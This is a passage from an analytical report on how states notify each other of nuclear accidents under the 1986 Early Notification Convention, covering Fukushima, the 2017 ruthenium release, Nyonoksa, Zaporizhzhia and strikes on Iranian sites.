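The information that a neighbouring country needs most arrived late. The IAEA first included radiation levels outside the plant in its summaries on 16 March, the day after the heaviest contamination of land. It added figures for food and water on 20 March, for material deposited on the ground on 21 March, and for individual radioactive substances in air, food and seawater on 23 March. The Agency asked the weather centres for forecasts on the first day, but more than 31 hours passed before it posted any for other governments.

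The Agency reported dramatic events faster as the crisis went on. It sent contact points updated information on the explosion at reactor 1 about three hours after it happened. Two days later, it confirmed the explosion at reactor 3 within 44 minutes.

Governments abroad filled the gaps with their own estimates, some of which were wrong. On 16 March the head of the US nuclear regulator wrongly told Congress that the pool of used fuel at reactor 4 had no water left. The same day, the United States advised its citizens to stay at least 80 kilometres from the plant, while Japan had evacuated people within 20 kilometres. A reliable figure for the water level would have reduced the alarm, but the Japanese government did not have one.

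### Will, knowledge or mandate

In May 2011, Japan's government set up the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, which had interviewed 456 people by mid-December. Its *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) is mostly about what people responding to the accident did not know. The tsunami had carried away many radiation monitors, and others had lost power. The emergency centre near the plant had no air filters, so its staff had to leave as radiation rose. Even the plant's staff wrongly believed that a backup cooling system at reactor 1 was working.

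Some of this ignorance was avoidable. NISA's officials in Tokyo knew that information from the plant was arriving slowly, but they did not think to install a terminal in their office for TEPCO's teleconference link with the site, and they sent nobody to TEPCO's headquarters to find out more. In the prime minister's building, ministers made decisions on the fifth floor while the officials who were supposed to gather information for them sat in the basement, largely unaware of the discussions upstairs.

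The government also failed to share some of the information it had. SPEEDI, its computer system for forecasting the path of a plume, had lost its data from the plant, but runs that assumed a nominal release still showed which way the material was going. The Investigation Committee found that these forecasts could have helped people choose a safer direction in which to flee, but no ministry took responsibility for publishing them. A science ministry official later told a parliamentary inquiry that his ministry had passed them to the US military on 14 March, nine days before the Japanese public saw any. The United States therefore got useful data through its own channels sooner than the treaty system could supply it.

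Officials were also reluctant to admit how severe the accident was. The committee criticized delayed announcements, withheld press releases and ambiguous explanations, especially about whether the cores had melted. TEPCO did not acknowledge the meltdowns until May.

The IAEA could do little about any of this. Its staff "verified" Japanese messages, which in the Agency's usage means checking that a message is clear, consistent and properly understood, not that it is true. The Director General, Yukiya Amano, had no power to demand anything, but in the first week he flew to Tokyo to press for more openness and sent liaison officers to improve communication with NISA.

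Most of the information missing in the first days was therefore missing because Japan did not have it, but Japan was slow to admit that the cores had melted because it was unwilling to do so. The IAEA's weak mandate caused neither problem, but it left no one outside Japan in a position to correct them.

### The water discharge in April

Three weeks into the crisis, TEPCO discharged less-contaminated water into the Pacific to make room for highly radioactive water that had collected in the reactor buildings. Japan confirmed to the IAEA that the discharge had begun on 4 April and that it planned to release 11,500 tonnes. *Fukushima Daiichi water only lightly contaminated*, in Maclean's, reports that TEPCO had released 10,393 tonnes by 10 April, with radioactivity about 100 times the legal limit in some samples.

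South Korea and China complained that they had received no advance warning of the discharge. South Korean diplomats in Tokyo also suggested that the discharge might break international law, according to the South Korean news agency Yonhap, cited by AFP (2011). The South Korean government said it might ask to run its own tests on the seawater.

The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan defends radioactive water disposal, vows to fully inform world* (2011), a Kyodo News report, gives Japan's defence. Foreign Minister Takeaki Matsumoto denied any breach of the Convention and said that Tokyo had briefed foreign diplomats some hours before the discharge began. Chief government spokesman Yukio Edano said Japan had told the IAEA rather than individual neighbours because the plant faces the Pacific and the water would not immediately contaminate other countries. NISA's spokesman apologized for the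 anxiety it had caused.

The Investigation Committee agreed with the neighbouring countries that the discharge had begun immediately after the decision, without prior explanation to them. It thought this might not have violated any treaty but could have damaged other countries' trust in Japan. Both accounts can be roughly true if diplomats heard in the afternoon about a decision that was no longer open to discussion.

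Japan had a fairly strong legal position under the Convention. It is hard to call a planned discharge an accident, even if an accident had made it necessary, and Article 2 allows a state to notify others through the IAEA in any case. The law of the sea was a more promising basis for complaint, because it requires a state to tell others immediately about pollution that is likely to damage them, but South Korea would have had to show that damage was likely. TEPCO estimated the radioactivity of the whole discharge at 0.15 terabecquerels (trillion becquerels). An uncontrolled leak from reactor 2 in the first week of April had released about 4,700 terabecquerels into the sea, some 30,000 times as much.

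Japan's neighbours protested more about the smaller release because it was deliberate. TEPCO could not have given a day's notice of a leak, but Japan could easily have telephoned Seoul before the valves were opened. Not doing so was a minor failure of will by a government that was overwhelmed at the time.

### What a silent state faces

Suppose that a government with much worse intentions keeps a serious release to itself, and a neighbour finds out. Article 11 of the Convention sets out what the neighbour can do:

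1. It asks for consultations, and the two states try to settle the dispute by negotiation or in any other peaceful way they can agree on.
2. If they have not settled it within a year of the request, either can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice.
3. If they choose arbitration but cannot agree within six months on how to organize it, either can ask the president of the Court or the Secretary-General of the United Nations to appoint arbitrators.

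A tribunal might therefore not exist until 18 months after the first complaint. It could rule on who was right, but too late to protect anyone from the release.

Any state can also exempt itself from arbitration, the Court or both when it joins. According to IAEA records, 37 states have rejected both, including the United States, Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan, Ukraine, Spain, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. They run roughly seven in ten of the world's power reactors. Israel has also opted out and North Korea never ratified the treaty, so the United Kingdom is the only country with nuclear weapons that has accepted the procedures. Iraq's declaration is narrower and rejects only arbitrators whom an outside official appoints.

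A state that has opted out can neither sue nor be sued under the Convention. Of the 132 states that are parties, 95 have not opted out, so only about half of all possible pairs of states could end up before a tribunal without a further agreement. For example, Sweden could not use Article 11 to sue Russia over another accident like Chernobyl, and China could not have used it to sue Japan in 2011.

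Neither South Korea nor Japan has opted out, so Seoul could have asked for consultations over the April discharge and gone to arbitration a year later. It did not, presumably because its case was weak and it preferred Japanese cooperation to a judgment. No state is known to have taken a dispute under the Convention to arbitration or to the Court in the treaty's 40 years, and opt-outs cannot be the only reason.

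Under Article 11, the IAEA can consult with a state about a dispute, but only another state can take the dispute to arbitration or the Court. The treaty provides for no inspections, no penalties and no committee to check compliance. Nor does it require the parties to review each other's conduct at regular meetings, as the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety does for power reactors. Each party to that convention must submit a national report for the others to question at a periodic meeting (IAEA, 2024). The national offices responsible for notification do meet under the IAEA's auspices, but they discuss procedures and equipment, and the 1986 Convention does not require them to explain any past failure to notify.

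### State responsibility and the missing Chernobyl claims

A state that breaks a treaty is responsible under general international law, even if the treaty provides no penalty. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001. The state must stop the breach and make full reparation for the injury it has caused, which can mean compensation or simply an acknowledgement of wrongdoing. The injured state may take countermeasures, which are proportionate steps that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending its own obligations under another agreement, but it may not use force.

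These rules give a neighbouring state more options than Article 11 does, but the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some way.

The neighbour would also have to separate the harm caused by the lack of a prompt warning from the harm caused by the accident. Suppose a release costs a country's farmers 100 million euros, and a prompt warning would have let them save 20 million by bringing in their cows. A claim for late notification is worth 20 million. To recover the other 80 million, the country must show that the accident itself resulted from a breach, usually a failure to take proper care. The claim for late notification can be very small. In Sweden in 1986, for example, an earlier warning would have prevented little of the dose.

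A court might award no money for a failure to notify. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had approved two pulp mills on a shared river without first giving the notice that a treaty with Argentina required. Argentina failed to prove that the mills had caused unlawful pollution, and the Court held that its finding of a breach was sufficient satisfaction and awarded no compensation.

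No government made a formal claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl, although several considered it and the damage was real. Sweden, West Germany and the United Kingdom all compensated their own farmers, and the British government kept restrictions on some upland sheep until 2012. Several things counted against a claim:

- The Soviet Union had joined none of the treaties on liability for nuclear damage, and it had not accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction.
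- Lawyers disagreed about whether a state had to pay for all transboundary damage or only for damage caused by its own negligence.
- Soviet officials could argue that foreign governments had brought some losses on themselves by setting food limits too strictly, and those limits did differ from country to country.
- Most of the potential claimants had reactors of their own, and a successful claim would have set a precedent against them.

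The last reason was probably the most important. A government with a weak legal case can still send a bill and use it in negotiations, but France, West Germany and the United Kingdom had good reason to avoid setting a precedent that such bills must be paid. Western governments also wanted Gorbachev to continue opening up, and a claim would have punished him for what his officials had disclosed since April.

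### Does leaving out blame help?

Supporters of the Convention can answer that its weakness is deliberate. More states join a treaty that does not assign blame, because membership carries little risk, and they report more honestly because they expect help rather than a lawsuit.

The evidence that undemanding terms widened the Convention's membership is good but not decisive. Effectively every country with nuclear power has joined, whereas the 1963 Vienna Convention on civil liability, which makes plant operators pay for damage, has fewer than 50 parties. The clause letting states opt out of binding dispute settlement presumably helped too, since more than a quarter of the Convention's parties have used it and some of them might otherwise have stayed away. But almost every country with power reactors has also joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, with Iran the main exception, even though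 its members have to submit to questioning at review meetings. Governments seem to object much more to paying and being taken to court than to explaining themselves. The drafters could probably have added a review meeting to the notification treaty without losing important members.

The evidence on candour is weaker. Japan admitted an international mission of 18 experts while the accident was still going on, and the IAEA says the plant's operator and the authorities cooperated fully with an earlier team. Japan might have been more guarded if neighbours had been preparing claims. Yet it faced no penalty under the Convention for reporting a meltdown and still took two months to acknowledge one. Officials have other reasons to keep quiet, such as fear of panic and the effect on their careers, and a lenient treaty does not remove them.

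Japan's use of Article 3 also counts against the argument. If governments were relaxed about a treaty without penalties, Japan should have had no difficulty giving notice under Article 2, which would have added only a duty to answer questions. Soviet specialists presented their August 1986 report to a sympathetic audience of fellow specialists and still concealed what was wrong with the reactor's design. Leaving out blame probably helps technical staff talk to each other, but it has not been enough to make governments volunteer embarrassing information, and the silences of later years fit the same pattern.

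### The attempt at reform

On 28 March 2011, with the reactors still out of control, Amano called a ministerial conference on nuclear safety, which met in Vienna from 20 to 24 June. The agenda included the accident and the response to emergencies. Amano proposed that the IAEA analyse the information it received from the accident state and explain how a crisis might develop, rather than only pass the information on. He also wanted the Agency to send experts to review the safety of randomly chosen reactors.

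The ministers asked him to turn such ideas into a plan. The Board approved the IAEA Action Plan on Nuclear Safety in September, and the General Conference endorsed it nine days later. The plan had 12 parts and imposed no new legal duties. Germany and some other governments were disappointed that reviews of power plants would remain voluntary, while the United States, China and India were among those that wanted them to stay voluntary.

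One part encouraged the parties to consider proposals to amend both the Early Notification Convention and the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Russia had made such proposals that year. In April, on the twenty-fifth anniversary of Chernobyl, President Dmitry Medvedev had called for stricter international rules, with firmer duties for governments to respond to an accident and inform others about it. However, Russia, which had inherited the Soviet Union's place in the treaty, did not withdraw its opt-out from arbitration and the Court.

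Article 14 makes the Convention hard to amend and lets parties easily avoid being bound by any amendment. A single party can propose a change, but a conference is held only if a majority of the parties request one. Two-thirds of all the parties must then vote to adopt the change, so a state that does not attend in effect votes against it. An amendment enters into force once three states have consented to it, and it binds only the states that consent.

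The Convention now has 132 state parties, so it takes 67 to call a conference and 88 to adopt an amendment. The four international organizations that have joined add no votes. In mid-2011 there were about 107 state parties, and an amendment would have needed only some 72 votes. About 25 states have joined since then, none of which operated a nuclear power plant when it joined. Wider membership has therefore made the treaty harder to strengthen, because an amendment now needs the votes of many governments with little interest in the subject.

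A proposal to abolish the opt-out from Article 11 would presumably get no votes from the 37 states that have used it. That would leave 95 possible votes, only seven more than necessary. Even if the amendment passed, it would achieve little, because the United States, Russia and China could decline to join it and stay under the old text.

The parties never called a conference to amend the Early Notification Convention. Besides the voting rule, they had substantive reasons to hesitate. If they had reopened Article 1, countries such as India and Saudi Arabia could have demanded that it cover nuclear weapons, which would have put the bargain of August 1986 at risk. It was also hard to argue that Fukushima had exposed a gap in the text, because Japan had warned the IAEA within hours and an amendment could not have restored power to radiation monitors. The stronger case for reform concerned the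 discretion that Article 1 gives the accident state. Japan's use of the voluntary clause illustrated that discretion well, but the discretion did little visible harm in 2011.

The attempt to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety suggests how a conference to amend the Early Notification Convention would have ended. In 2013, Switzerland proposed requiring its members to design new reactors so that an accident would not cause long-term land contamination, and to upgrade old ones towards the same goal. The United States and other countries opposed changing the treaty. In February 2015, a diplomatic conference instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar principles but is not binding.

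### Stronger standards and a new task for the IAEA

Governments found it easier to change the IAEA's role than their obligations to each other. Under the Action Plan, the Agency must inform states and the public during an emergency about its possible consequences, including "analysis of available information and prognosis of possible scenarios" (quoted in Buglova). Before 2011 it mostly passed on what the state where the accident happened had confirmed. Now its experts are expected to work out, for example, how long a damaged reactor can go without cooling, how much might escape if it melts, and which countries the plume could reach. They may draw on other member states' expertise and equipment.

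The Agency had already shown at Fukushima why an outside opinion is useful. Its own monitoring teams measured contamination in Japan from 18 March. On 30 March it announced that a reading at Iitate, a village about 40 kilometres north-west of the plant and well outside the evacuation zone, exceeded one of its criteria for evacuation. It advised the Japanese government to assess the situation carefully. The Agency could raise the question only because it was not limited to relaying official figures. Japanese officials at first saw no need to move anyone, but on 22 April they included Iitate in a new evacuation area.

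The Agency also revised its safety requirements for emergencies. The 2015 edition, GSR Part 7, replaced GS-R-2, as the IAEA's *Arrangements for the Termination of a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency* notes. Under GSR Part 7, governments are to plan for monitoring and food restrictions much further from a plant than the zones they prepare to evacuate. For a large reactor, the IAEA suggests preparing for food restrictions up to 300 kilometres away, which in Europe often means planning with several neighbouring countries. A government that has made these plans has already identified many of the people it would need to warn.

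The Board can adopt standards without waiting for 132 ratifications, and staff can revise them as knowledge improves. Standards bind the IAEA in its own operations and states that receive its assistance, but they bind other states only to the extent that those states write them into national law. A government that ignores them does not break a treaty, although it would find it harder to claim afterwards that it could not have been expected to do better.

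The Agency's new assessment role has a similar limit. The Agency can question an accident state's account once it has independent evidence, such as readings from other countries or satellite images. Before a release begins, it usually has little such evidence, and the Action Plan gave it no right to demand data from the plant.

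## Unreported releases and attacks on nuclear sites, 2017 to 2026

On 2 October 2017, a laboratory in Milan told colleagues abroad that it had found radioactive ruthenium-106 on an air filter. Laboratories in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway reported the same substance later that day. Since Fukushima, the IAEA had been expected to analyse accidents as well as pass on messages, and within a week it was asking governments across Europe whether they knew of a source. None of them named one, and no state accepted responsibility for the release.

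### The ruthenium cloud

Ruthenium-106 forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split, and it takes about a year to lose half its activity. It is plentiful in used reactor fuel, and doctors use tiny amounts of it to treat eye tumours. The air normally contains none. Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, compiled more than 1,100 air measurements and about 200 measurements of fallout from some 330 places. They include these peaks:

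| Station | Sampling period in 2017 | Ruthenium-106 (thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Zimnicea, Romania | 30 September | 176 |
| Prague | 1–2 October | 58 |
| Udine, Italy | 3 October | 54 |
| Argayash, southern Urals | 26 September – 1 October | 46 |
| Vienna | 2–3 October | 42 |
| Stockholm | 1–3 October | 15 |
| Helsinki | 3–4 October | 0.85 |
| Nice | 2–9 October | 0.05 |

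These figures are not directly comparable. The cloud took one to three days to pass most places, so a filter that ran for a week also collected several days of clean air, which lowered its average. Romania changed its filters several times a day, so it recorded the highest peaks. When Masson and colleagues recalculated every reading as a seven-day average, Romania no longer stood out, and levels were similar from the Urals to central Europe.

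The Milan laboratory sent its alert through the Ring of Five, the informal group of European laboratories, on a Monday, when most of them change their weekly filters. By then the most concentrated part of the cloud had crossed Romania.

### Tracing the source

The scientists first ruled out the most likely explanations. A reactor accident would have released many substances, but the filters held almost nothing except ruthenium. A steelworks could have melted a medical source, as at Algeciras in 1998, but a ruthenium source for eye treatment holds less than 10 million becquerels, so a release of this size would have required about 25 million such sources. If a satellite with a ruthenium battery had burned up on re-entry, the air should have been more radioactive at higher altitudes. But the station on the Sonnblick, an Austrian mountain over 3,000 metres high, recorded about a thirtieth of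 the level in the valley town of Klagenfurt. No space agency was missing a satellite either.

The only remaining possible source was a plant that handles used nuclear fuel. The Romanian readings showed that the plant was far away, because stations across the country detected the cloud at the same time, and a cloud has to travel far to spread 600 kilometres wide. The cloud also crossed Romania from east to west.

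France's radiation protection institute, IRSN, used a computer model to narrow down where the release came from. It divided Europe into equal squares, simulated a release from each one and compared the results with 368 measurements from 28 countries. The best matches lay between the Volga and the Urals. IRSN's *Detection of ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2017) estimates the release at between 100 and 300 terabecquerels (trillion becquerels) and dates it to some time in the last week of September. Masson and colleagues put it at 250 terabecquerels. That is a small fraction of the ruthenium that escaped from Chernobyl, but nearly 500 times as much as a 1993 explosion at a Siberian reprocessing plant released.

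The region contains Mayak, a large complex near the city of Chelyabinsk that reprocesses used fuel. It once made plutonium for Soviet bombs, and a waste tank exploded there in 1957, forcing more than 10,000 people from their homes. Masson and colleagues calculated the path of the air that reached Zimnicea on 30 September and found that some of it had passed close to Mayak on 25 or 26 September.

The filters contained traces of ruthenium-103, which loses half its activity in 39 days. Its proportion showed that the fuel had left the reactor about a year and a half to two years earlier. Reprocessing plants usually let fuel cool for longer; the French plant at La Hague waits at least four years. Mayak, however, had an order for a very strong cerium-144 source for a physics experiment in Italy. Such a source was easier to make from fuel that had cooled for less time, and Mayak cancelled the order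 soon after the release.

*Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) examined the stable ruthenium isotopes on a filter from Vienna. The mix of these isotopes depends on how much of the fuel's energy came from splitting plutonium, which differs between power reactors and reactors that make material for bombs. The mix on the filter matched spent fuel from a Russian-designed power reactor. Mayak regularly reprocesses this type of fuel.

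The case against Mayak is strong but circumstantial, and measurements from the surrounding area are its weakest part. A French campaign group, CRIIRAD, sampled eight soils about 16 kilometres from the plant and found raised ruthenium in only one. Official Russian measurements in the area were also lower than expected for a release of this size. The cloud could have left in a narrow band between the sampling points, or ruthenium released as a gas could settle differently from how it is modelled. A few dozen soil samples from inside the site would probably have resolved the question.

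### What Russia said

Rosatom, the state corporation that owns Mayak, denied in October that the ruthenium came from Russia. According to The Watchers (2017), Rosatom cited data from the national weather service as showing that none had been detected on Russian territory between 25 September and 7 October, except in St Petersburg. On 21 November the service reported that it had measured ruthenium in the southern Urals in late September. Rosatom's statement was therefore false, but it is unclear whether the people who wrote it knew that.

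Mayak denied responsibility the same day. In December Russian officials suggested that a satellite was the source, which the IAEA had already investigated and ruled out. A deputy director of the Russian Academy of Sciences' nuclear safety institute argued that if Mayak had been the source, the soil around it would have been hundreds of thousands of times more radioactive than normal. The institute invited foreign experts to join a commission, which met in January and April 2018. Its members agreed that around 100 terabecquerels had been released, but they did not agree on where. The Russian nuclear regulator's representative told them he had inspected Mayak in November and seen no sign of anything unusual from October.

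European regulators asked for permission to take measurements on the site. Their joint group, ENSREG, reported in its statement *2017* that the request "did not receive a positive answer". If Russia had been confident of its case, it would have had good reason to agree, although the site's military past gives it another possible motive for keeping foreigners out.

The IAEA had written to 43 member states on 7 October, and its centre in Vienna collected the replies through USIE, its restricted website. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 36 countries had sent measurements by 13 October, when the IAEA circulated a summary on the site. Someone leaked the summary. ENSREG notes that anyone may use a later table of readings, IAEA's *Status of Measurements of Ru-106 and Ru-103 in Europe* (2017), but that only registered users of the website can open it. Russia replied with readings from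 six places, according to Safecast, a volunteer radiation monitoring group. It answered the question about a source by referring the IAEA to Rosatom's statement that there had been no incident at any of its sites.

### Did silence breach the treaty?

Mayak is a nuclear fuel cycle facility, a type that Article 1 lists, and the ruthenium crossed many borders. If Mayak was the source, Russia's duty to notify depends on whether the release "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state.

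The doses abroad were tiny. IRSN calculates that an adult who breathed air with one becquerel of ruthenium-106 per cubic metre for a year would receive 0.5 millisieverts. Someone who breathed the peak level at Zimnicea for three days, far longer than it lasted, would have received about 0.0007 millisieverts, less than natural background radiation delivers in three hours. By any usual standard, the release had no radiological safety significance in Romania or anywhere further west.

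But the treaty asks what a release *could* do, and the doses near the source were another matter. IRSN judged that after an accident of this size in France, the authorities would have had to protect people within a few kilometres, and that food would have exceeded European limits for a few tens of kilometres. Mayak is a little under 200 kilometres from Kazakhstan. The round values from the earlier iodine example give an idea of what might have happened there if the wind had blown that way:

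1. At 18 kilometres an hour, a cloud 40 kilometres wide and 1 kilometre deep carries 200 million cubic metres of air past the border every second.
2. If 250 terabecquerels pass in that air and settle at 2 millimetres a second, they leave about 2,500 becquerels on each square metre, or 25,000 if it rains.
3. If leaves catch 30 per cent of this and a square metre yields 2 kilograms of greens, each kilogram holds about 375 becquerels in dry weather and 3,750 in rain.

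The European limit for such food is 1,250 becquerels per kilogram. The greens would have stayed below the limit in dry weather but reached three times the limit in rain. The result could be wrong by a factor of three, but it still shows that a warning might have been useful to Kazakh farmers.

Russia could answer that the weather was settled and its forecasters knew the air was moving towards the Mediterranean. That is a reasonable defence if somebody made the forecast at the time. The better reading is still that a government that knew hundreds of terabecquerels had escaped should have sent a short message and let its neighbours judge for themselves.

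Nobody outside Russia can show that the Russian government knew about the release. Mayak's managers may have hidden it from Moscow or may not have understood its size, and the Convention requires a state to report only the information it has. A breach is therefore possible but unproven. Russia's reply to the IAEA adds little to the legal case, since no article requires a state to answer the Agency's questions when it has reported no accident. The people most at risk lived in the villages around the plant, and the Convention does not protect them because it deals only with harm to other states.

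### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval missile range near Nyonoksa, a village on the White Sea, killed at least five people. The Russian defence ministry said that a liquid-fuelled rocket engine had blown up and that nothing harmful had escaped. Officials in Severodvinsk, a city about 30 kilometres away, reported a brief rise in radiation and then removed the notice from their website. Two days later Rosatom acknowledged that five of its employees had died while working on an "isotope power source" for the engine.

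American officials gave a different account. That October, Thomas DiNanno of the US State Department told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had caused the explosion while the Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea. The missile, called Burevestnik, is supposed to use a small reactor to fly almost without limit.

Whether the Convention applied depends on which account is correct. Article 1 covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which Moser reads as including military reactors, so a reactor in a missile would count. Rosatom described an isotope power source, which is a battery like those on some satellites rather than a reactor. The Convention covers such batteries only in space objects, and the other radioisotope uses it lists are civilian, so on Rosatom's account the accident would fall outside Article 1.

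Physical evidence favours the reactor, though the early signs were mixed. A University of Vienna web page (2019) counted the brief rise in radiation in Severodvinsk, and the apparent failure of officials to hand out iodine, as evidence against a typical reactor accident. On 26 August, the Russian weather service named the substances it had found in the city. They included barium-139, which loses half its activity in less than an hour and a half. Barium-139 comes from splitting atoms, so a chain reaction, which an isotope battery doesn't have, must have been under way within hours of the measurement.

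Even so, Russia probably had no duty to notify. The nearest foreign territory, in Finland, is more than 400 kilometres away, and a missile reactor contains far less radioactive material than a power station. Norway found a trace of iodine-131 near its Russian border in the following days but could not link it to the explosion. The Soviet Union's 1986 promise on weapons did not require notification either, because it concerned nuclear weapons and nuclear explosions with serious effects abroad.

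### The stations that went quiet

Five Russian stations then stopped sending data to the CTBTO, the organization that monitors for secret nuclear tests. The two nearest the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped on 10 August. Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* reports that Russian officials told the CTBTO of "communication and network issues". Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August (The Moscow Times, 2019). Peleduy also went offline. By 20 August, Bilibino and Peleduy were transmitting again and sending data from the days they had missed (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019).

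Many experts suspected that Russia had switched the stations off. In *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019), Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center, a research institute in California, says Russia apparently did not want others to learn about a release. Arms Control Wonk's *Guest Post* (2019) considers the long odds of several detectors failing at once by chance. If each station is out of action one day in twenty, two particular stations will both be out on about one day in 400.

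That calculation assumes that the faults are unrelated, but a broken data link can stop several stations from transmitting at once. A cover-up also doesn't easily explain the outage at Bilibino. The station is in the far east of Siberia, outside the path that the CTBTO had calculated for any plume, so its data should have shown nothing worth hiding. Perhaps somebody ordered a general shutdown without checking which stations were in the plume's path. Deliberate interference is the likelier explanation for Dubna and Kirov, but it remains an inference from the timing.

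The South China Morning Post's *Global network's nuclear sensors in Russia went offline* reports that Russia also said it had no obligation to share the data. The claim had some merit, because the test ban treaty has never entered into force. In the ruthenium case, Russia could not stop laboratories in Milan or Vienna from measuring air that came from Russia. But Russians operate the stations closest to an accident on Russian soil, and this episode showed that Russia can withhold their data.

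### An occupied plant

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine on 4 March 2022. It has six reactors and is the largest in Europe. If the plant released radioactive material, which state would have to warn other countries?

Article 1 places the duty to notify on a state when an accident involves its own facilities or activities, or those of people or companies "under its jurisdiction or control". Ukraine has the better claim to jurisdiction over the Zaporizhzhia plant, which stands on its territory and belongs to Energoatom, a Ukrainian state company licensed by the Ukrainian regulator. Russia has control, since its soldiers guard the site and a company set up by Rosatom runs it. Because the article uses "or", the natural reading is that both states would have to notify.

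The article covers a state's activities as well as its facilities. Operating a reactor is an activity, so the article applies to an occupier running Zaporizhzhia even though the plant still belongs to Ukraine. If the duty to warn depended on lawful title, an unlawful occupier would not have to give notice. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in its 1971 opinion on South Africa's unlawful presence in Namibia, where it held that a state's liability for acts affecting other states rests on physical control of a territory, whether or not its title is good.

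In practice, Ukraine's duty to report would be much smaller than Russia's. Ukraine must report only the information available to it, which might be little more than readings from its own detectors across the river, while Russia would have the readings from inside the plant. Russia might use its notification to present Zaporizhzhia as a Russian plant, and Ukraine would presumably protest. Neighbouring countries could use the figures without accepting that claim. They might also receive two messages that blame different armies, but this would matter little to forecasters, who need the size and height of the release.

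Russia and Ukraine have both reported to the IAEA. Three days before the seizure, Russia told the Agency in writing that its forces controlled the area around the plant. Most of the early news about the plant itself came from the Ukrainian regulator, whose staff there continued to work under Russian command. On 6 March the regulator told the Agency that Russian forces had cut some mobile and internet connections and that it was having trouble contacting the plant.

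IAEA experts have been at the plant since September 2022. Small teams live there and rotate roughly every two months, and Russia was expecting the thirty-seventh team in November 2026. The experts can see firsthand whether a power line is working or a generator has started. This gives other governments an account of the plant's condition that comes from neither army.

The experts have been much less useful in establishing who fired at the Zaporizhzhia plant. Both countries have criticized the Agency for not naming those responsible. *Ki áll a zaporizzsjai támadások mögött?* (2025), in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Hírlap, reports the response that its director general, Rafael Grossi, gave in December 2025. He said the Agency would need a forensic examination of the debris to identify them, and that after 24 or 30 hours someone may have moved or altered it. In November 2026 he added that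 his staff were observers rather than political analysts, according to Javan Online's *توجیه گروسی در خصوص عدم محکومیت حملات اوکراین به نیروگاه زاپروژیه* (2026). He said the Agency should tell the world quickly about attacks, including those it cannot verify, but should stay out of the accusations.

That is probably the right choice. The teams need Russia's permission to enter the plant and Ukraine's cooperation to keep the lines and the route to it safe. If the Agency blamed one side on weak evidence, it might lose its only means of observing the reactors.

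### Twenty-eight power cuts

The plant's situation has worsened sharply. All six reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling, and the pumps need electricity from outside. The plant lost all outside power for the eleventh time on 6 December 2025, nearly four years into the war, and has lost it 17 more times since then.

Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant lost external power for the twenty-eighth time at 5:28 a.m. on 25 November 2026, when its last working power line failed, according to Report.az's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026). Four of the 19 emergency diesel generators started automatically. Staff later stopped two of them and turned off the heating to save fuel, although the temperature had dropped to freezing. The IAEA estimated that the remaining fuel would last more than ten days. The next day it was negotiating a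 ninth local ceasefire so that crews could repair the line.

The Agency said that the cause was "reportedly" military activity. The Russian-run management said only that protective equipment had disconnected the line and that the generators were working normally, according to VietNamNet's *IAEA muốn Nga và Ukraine ngừng bắn*. Energoatom and the Agency also count the outages differently, as Fakti.bg's *IAEA* (2026) explains. After the twenty-seventh outage, on 8 November, Energoatom counted 16 in 2026 alone.

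None of these power cuts would have triggered the duty to notify. While the generators run, a release is possible but not likely, and Article 1 requires it to be likely. After years without a chain reaction, the fuel also gives off much less heat than Fukushima's did, so staff would have far longer to restore cooling. If the diesel were running out and nobody could deliver more, the duty would apply before any radioactive material escaped. The IAEA staff stationed at the plant would then probably raise the alarm before either government sent a notification.

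### What Iran reported

Israel bombed Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on 13 June 2025. The same day, Grossi told the IAEA's board that Iran had confirmed the strike and reported no rise in radiation outside the site. The United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June, and Iran again reported within hours that radiation outside the sites was normal.

These reports were quick and, as far as anyone can tell, accurate, but they left out a great deal. Iran suspended its cooperation with the Agency at the start of July, inspectors left the country, and for months afterwards the Agency could not establish the condition or location of Iran's highly enriched uranium. That uranium matters mainly because somebody could make a bomb from it. Enrichment plants pose a chemical and radiological danger to people nearby, but they contain none of the iodine and caesium that a damaged reactor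 can release across a border.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026. The IAEA first said that it had seen no rise in radiation in Iran or neighbouring countries, according to UNN's *IAEA found no signs of radioactive contamination after airstrikes on Iranian territory* (2026). In early March it relied on satellite images, which showed damage to two buildings near Isfahan but none to any facility holding nuclear material. The Greek news report *ΟΗΕ*, from myportal.gr, notes that IAEA inspectors had not been inside Natanz since the previous June.

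The fighting then came close to Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power plant, on the Persian Gulf. In March Iran told the IAEA of three strikes in the area within ten days, according to Republika's *Нов напад во близина на нуклеарната централа Бушер во Иран*. Iran reported no damage to the reactor and no release after the third strike, and the plant continued to operate. The IAEA said the attackers had also hit the Khondab research reactor, which contained no declared nuclear material, and a steelworks that used sealed radioactive sources.

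The IAEA could check part of this. After one Iranian report of a projectile near Bushehr, it compared new satellite images with what it knew of the site. It confirmed an impact 75 metres from the perimeter but saw no damage to the plant. Avaz's *IAEA potvrdila raketne udare u blizini iranske nuklearne elektrane Bušer* dates Iran's report to the week before the confirmation.

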